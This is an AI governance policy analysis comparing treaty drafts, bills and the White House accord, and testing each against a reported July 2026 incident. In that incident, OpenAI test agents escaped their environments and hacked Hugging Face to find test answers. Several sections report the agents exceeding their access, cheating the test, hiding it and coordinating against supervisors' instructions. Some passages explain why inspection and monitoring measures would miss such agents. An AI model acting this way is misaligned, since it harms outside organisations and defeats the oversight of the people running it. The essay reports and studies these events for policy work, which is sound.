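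The House and Senate employ lawyers who draft legislation, so members of Congress can turn one page into a bill, and an outside group's draft saves them relatively little work. A British backbencher gets much less drafting help, so ControlAI's complete bill was probably worth more to Sobel than CAIP's was to any senator.

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, asking for comments before they introduced it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Comments on a draft like this can change what Congress votes on, but nobody had agreed to introduce CAIP's bill, so comments on it could only improve the document.

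The comparison is not entirely fair to CAIP, because its bill was more demanding than either senators' framework and appeared when few members of Congress thought AI was urgent. Having a sponsor also does not guarantee success, since none of these bills has become law. CAIP says three congressional offices accepted its edits to their own bills, for example to give a safety office more power. Those bills failed too, but for a small group with good lawyers, improving a bill that already has a sponsor looks like a better use of time than writing the most complete bill of 2024.

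### Modest measures or a halt

CAIP and PauseAI US also disagreed about how much to request. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. But when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, it got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, whereas staff invited it back when it proposed mandatory security audits. Green-Lowe preferred making some progress on a marginally helpful policy to making none on the best policy.

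He also argued that modest rules would make a later halt possible. If the government ordered a pause tomorrow, it would not know who owned the advanced chips or have enough experts to find out, and it would take months to start enforcing the order. Under CAIP's bill, the government would have begun collecting that information and hiring those experts immediately.

PauseAI US asks Congress for a pause, a bolder request than CAIP's. "If we pause, we win," it writes, adding that strong regulation would still make for a better world if the campaign fell short. It also believes its lobbying helps groups like CAIP, because a bold request makes a moderate one look reasonable. It fears that if nobody in Congress argues for a pause, those who describe AI as an arms race will persuade the country to go faster.

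MIRI objects to modest measures for a different reason. In its notes to the book's treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it says it does not recommend merely keeping open the option to shut down AI research later, because it thinks the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Its governance team still works on proposals for preserving that option.

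The evidence that bold requests help moderate groups is weaker than PauseAI US suggests. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group can increase support for a moderate one in the same movement. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, not from radical demands. PauseAI makes a radical demand but holds rallies with police permits, so it may not produce the effect.

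Green-Lowe's evidence is also dated, since it comes from meetings held before mid-2025. Since then, more than 30 Canadian legislators have signed a call for a prohibition, and Sanders and Casar have introduced a ban in Congress. Asking for a halt no longer ends every conversation, but the idea still has few sponsors and no reported Republican ones.

The two sides already overlap in practice. PauseAI US asks legislators to support a testing bill, and CAIP's bill would have let the president stop frontier AI. Both would benefit from a register of large data centres and a government office that understands them. If a legislator offered a weak law as the final settlement, they would have to choose, and MIRI's fear that time is short would be the strongest reason to refuse it. If the legislator offered it as a first step, it would make more sense to accept it and keep asking for the rest.

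## How the texts stood up to the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The break-in gave legislators a strong reason to look at these proposals. Most of the texts existed by then, so we can check what each would have done if it had been in force.

### The break-in and the cases that followed

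OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" that the company used only internally. The models got onto the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

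OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request and published a 91-page analysis. METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack.

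The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

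The draft texts regulate a system's size, abilities or effects, whatever its motives, so evidence about the agents' motives matters more for politics than for law. At first, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI said its models were only trying to solve the test. But by September, Axios was reporting that the agents had tried to hide their cheating and had acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

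Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq (2026), the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, not because they had deliberately escaped. Meta acknowledged a similar case, in which a misconfigured test gave one of its models internet access and the model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk.

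### What was ready before 16 July

| Date | Event | Days from Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Miotti publishes the compute-cap treaty | Over 2 years before |
| April 2024 | CAIP launches its licensing bill | Over 2 years before |
| 18 November 2025 | MIRI publishes its draft agreement | 240 before |
| 18 March 2026 | Sobel tables the shutdown amendment | 120 before |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders introduces a bill to stop new data centres | 113 before |
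| 22 May 2026 | ControlAI has the UK bill's text online | 55 before |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban | 49 after |
| 8 September 2026 | Sobel introduces the UK bill | 54 after |
| 11 September 2026 | UK government rejects the shutdown power | 57 after |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders introduces the US bill | 69 after |
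| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | 75 after |

The 54-day delay in Britain had little to do with drafting. The text was ready, but the House of Commons normally does not sit between late July and the start of September, so Sobel introduced the bill soon after MPs came back. In Washington, the text seems to have caused some of the delay. Sanders and Casar announced their bill without publishing its full wording, and introduced it 20 days later with a narrower definition of superintelligence.

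### Would the training have been legal?

MIRI's agreement would almost certainly have prohibited OpenAI from training the main model. OpenAI has not published how much computation the training took, but GPT-4 had already taken about 20 times the agreement's cap, and the largest training runs of 2025 took about 500 times the cap.

The result is the same under the other treaties with fixed limits. Under PauseAI's proposal, OpenAI would first have had to guarantee that the model was safe.

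Whether MIRI's agreement would have helped depends on when it began. MIRI imagined it taking effect one or two years after publication, so November 2026 at the earliest, which is after the July tests. If governments had adopted it before those tests but after OpenAI's main training run, OpenAI could have kept the model and continued to run it in a monitored data centre. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training might have helped, but only if the agents' behaviour came from training that OpenAI did after the agreement began.

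Inspectors would probably not have noticed the attack. One of MIRI's main technical checks is to slow the connections between groups of chips until they can no longer train a large model together. Agents that send each other text need very little capacity. Sanders' office mentions tens of thousands of messages. If there were 50,000, each of 2 kilobytes, a connection of one gigabit per second could carry them all in under a second:

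50,000 × 2 kilobytes = 100 megabytes = 0.8 gigabits

Rerunning a sample of the computations would not have helped much either, because OpenAI was testing a model, just as it would have declared. The agreement is meant to protect people by keeping such models from existing, so its checks are aimed at the wrong activity once a company has one.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let training continue until tests revealed a danger, looks a little better now that OpenAI has dated the behaviour to May. Government institutes that examined the model at intervals would have had about two months to find the problem. But they would have needed access to both the model and OpenAI's research environment, where the behaviour appeared. The UK's AI Security Institute has also found that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable, according to Mondaq.

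### A British law and a Californian company

The UK bill would probably not have covered OpenAI. Section 38 applies when a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that these tests did. A British victim would not have been enough, because the condition depends on where the developer works.

If OpenAI had run the same project from London, the bill would have applied because hacking is one of its precursor skills. Its definition of superintelligence would not have applied, because breaking into a private company does not show that a model can overcome the police or the armed forces. The tests alone might have been legal, since they measured the model's hacking skill rather than improving it. Training that rewarded successful break-ins would have been illegal once ministers had made the regulations that give the precursor rules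 their force.

The warning signs would have made OpenAI's position worse. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk when work has materially improved a precursor skill. A company that had seen its models escape from earlier tests would struggle to show it had given that risk due consideration.

If the outside partner that ran Anthropic's tests had been a London firm, a substantial part of the operational work would have happened in Britain, while the developer was in California. Prosecutors might then have found it easier to pursue the small testing firm than the company that built the model. The bill has no exemption for testers, and Britain has a strong interest in keeping testing firms in the country.

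### An unreleased model under the US pause

OpenAI's main model was almost certainly above the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI could not have trained, modified or deployed it during the pause, because the company had never released it.

If OpenAI had finished training the model before the pause began, it could still have argued that its internal testing wasn't deployment. If a court agreed, the July tests would have been legal under the pause. A drafter could rule out this defence by defining deployment to include any internal use in which a model can act on other computers.

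The permanent ban would have covered the model more clearly, since one of the traits it lists is the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI would have been breaking the law just by keeping the model. But a developer usually discovers such an ability by testing for it. Without a grace period or an exemption for testing, a company that tested for the trait and found it would be in more legal danger than one that never tested. The bill's penalties cover recklessness, which gives companies some reason to test, though the safest legal course might be to keep the results vague.

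Sanders and Casar also want their new department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". In this case, monitoring would probably have been more useful than the ban, because officials might have learned of the behaviour in May.

Several milder measures would not have applied to the incident because they take effect at release. Trump's order of June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access before releasing a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, but neither period would have started for a model that OpenAI was not about to release. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill fines developers for releasing a model without complying, and Baroness Kidron's "red lines" amendment requires approval before release. CAIP's old bill would have applied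 earlier, since it required a permit before training and another for the model's weights.

### A shutdown order would have come a week late

OpenAI worked out on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, that its agents were responsible. Until then, a minister could not have known which system to shut down unless another investigator had identified it first. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, which is correct if counted from 7 July.

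The British amendment would not have applied, because the agents were stealing test answers, which does not pose a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. NC12 probably also excludes unreleased models. The Lords version covers them, but a British minister could not close an American data centre.

An order would have been most useful in May or June, when OpenAI had warning signs but nobody outside the company had lost anything. Neither version of the amendment lets a minister act that early. Section 26 of the superintelligence bill does, because it allows the Home Secretary to suspend an activity if a company is likely to break the law. But the Home Secretary would have had to know about the near misses, and OpenAI had no duty to report them to a government. Without such a duty, even a well-drafted shutdown power depends on the company to report its own near misses.

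### Were legislators already moving?

Sobel had tabled his shutdown amendment four months before the attack, and the bill he later introduced was online about seven weeks before it. In his PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, written after OpenAI's admission, he called the attack an "early warning shot", urged the Lords to take up his amendment in the autumn and promised the bill for September. He seems to have used the incident as evidence for a plan he already had. He conceded that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but said it would force the government to reckon with the threat.

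The bill Sanders introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its findings begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe, and the version published by the U.S. Congress also lists billionaires' predictions that AI will replace workers. The bill would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI already had the chips it needed.

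By September Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence, and his reasons had changed too. The announcement called the new bill a response to "these recent events" and quoted the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". The incidents therefore probably influenced the American bill more than the British one. Sanders could use them to tell a simple story about companies losing control, and to hold the companies to their earlier promises to stop if their safeguards failed.

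Superintelligence had already come up in Congress, however. The Senate bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have required officials to consider "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" to prevent or manage it. The approaching elections also gave politicians a motive to propose AI policies. The Los Angeles Times reports that possible presidential candidates for 2028 had rushed to publish AI proposals in the weeks before Sanders introduced his bill, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced one the day before.

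In early September, ten House members from both parties cited the escaped agents in urging House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. ControlAI's pledge, the easiest text to support, gained few if any signatures between May and late August. The incidents gave people who already cared about AI better arguments and a better audience, but there is much less evidence that the incidents led more people to support a ban.

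### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a much milder text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation the US government's response to the safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

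The accord has what it calls four layers of controls and audits:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

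The accord's first layer directly addresses the July incidents. It requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Unlike Trump's June order, the accord also applies during training, so it would have covered OpenAI's unreleased model.

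The accord might not have prevented the attack. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. An internal team does little good if executives can ignore it, so the most promising part of the accord is the board committee, which would hear from the team and the auditor directly. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. A company that fails its audit does not have to tell the public or stop training.

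The table sets the accord beside the campaign groups' texts and the bills they influenced.

| Text | Readiness | Specificity | Political reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Full articles, but some inspection equipment does not exist | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, vague limits on research | No government has requested it |
| Compute-cap treaty | 14 articles, no inspectors | Same cap, counted in 32-bit operations | No government is known to have taken it up |
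| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Blueprint in treaty style | Limits of 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The 2023 summit declaration had no compute limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | Policy plan that diplomats would have to turn into a treaty | Bans abilities such as breaking out | ControlAI continues the national part through the UK bill |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A page or two of recommendations | No figure for its compute threshold | No state is known to back it |
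| PauseAI's treaty proposal | No articles | Three numerical conditions | Volunteers took a treaty request to Congress in April 2026 |
| CAIP's 2024 bill | Complete statute with permits and penalties | Four tiers, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP | No sponsor at its launch |
| ControlAI's UK pledge | Nothing to enact | Does not define superintelligence | Over 125 legislators, apparently no Westminster ministers |
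| UK shutdown amendment | Short clause, but ministers must make regulations | Requires a compromise and a catastrophic risk | 12 MPs sponsored NC12, and the government rejected the power |
| UK superintelligence bill | Complete statute, but key rules await regulations | Definition by effect, without a number | Over 70 MPs and peers support it, and the government refused |
| US superintelligence bill | Introduced, but needs a new department | Pause at 10²⁵ operations, broad list of banned traits | In committee in both chambers in November |
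| White House accord | Companies could start at once | No thresholds or common test | The president and six companies signed |

No text does well in all three columns. CAIP's bill and MIRI's agreement are among the most detailed, but neither has the backing of a government or a legislator. The most powerful supporters chose the accord, which limited them least and gives a company's lawyer almost nothing to check. Still, the support for the UK bill suggests that specific rules do not automatically put politicians off.

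### Why governments chose weaker texts

The American and British governments both responded to the crisis by extending policies they already had, although ControlAI and MIRI had texts ready. The policy-window argument treats this readiness as an advantage, but a finished draft from a campaign group was not enough when governments did not share its aims.

In Washington, the June order had already made cooperation with AI companies voluntary, and the accord added audits. The accord did not need a vote in Congress, a new agency or China's consent. It also suited Trump, who had rejected global control of AI at the United Nations a week earlier, as Roll Call reported. Signing anything like MIRI's agreement would have meant reversing that position, while the accord let him show concern about safety as companies continued to train larger models.

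The companies had good reasons to sign too. The accord committed them to controls that would help prevent another embarrassing break-in, and it left them in charge of the details. It also bound their main American competitors to the same promises, which matters to a company that fears losing customers if it alone spends more on safety. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, were proposing a pause of unknown length and the possible dissolution of the companies.

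The British government's choices followed a similar pattern. It already had a cyber security bill before Parliament, so it proposed adding rules to help it learn how AI incidents happen. For the larger problem, it chose diplomacy through the Manchester Compact over a ban at home. Its objection that Britain cannot stop AI development in other countries applies quite well to the July attack, which involved an American company. It is a weaker reason to reject preparation, since British hospitals could be the next victims wherever the agents run.

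Trump's choice of words may create another difficulty for supporters of a ban. On the day of the accord, he also ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. He asked Congress to put the new term into law. Sanders and Casar's bill has its own definition, so a court could distinguish the two meanings. Voters might find that harder if the government used "Super Intelligence" for software that answers tax questions while campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence.

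The signers of the accord disagreed about whether it was enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is consistent with Amodei's view, since it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators who codified them would have to add an auditor the companies do not choose, a duty to report near misses and a penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings.
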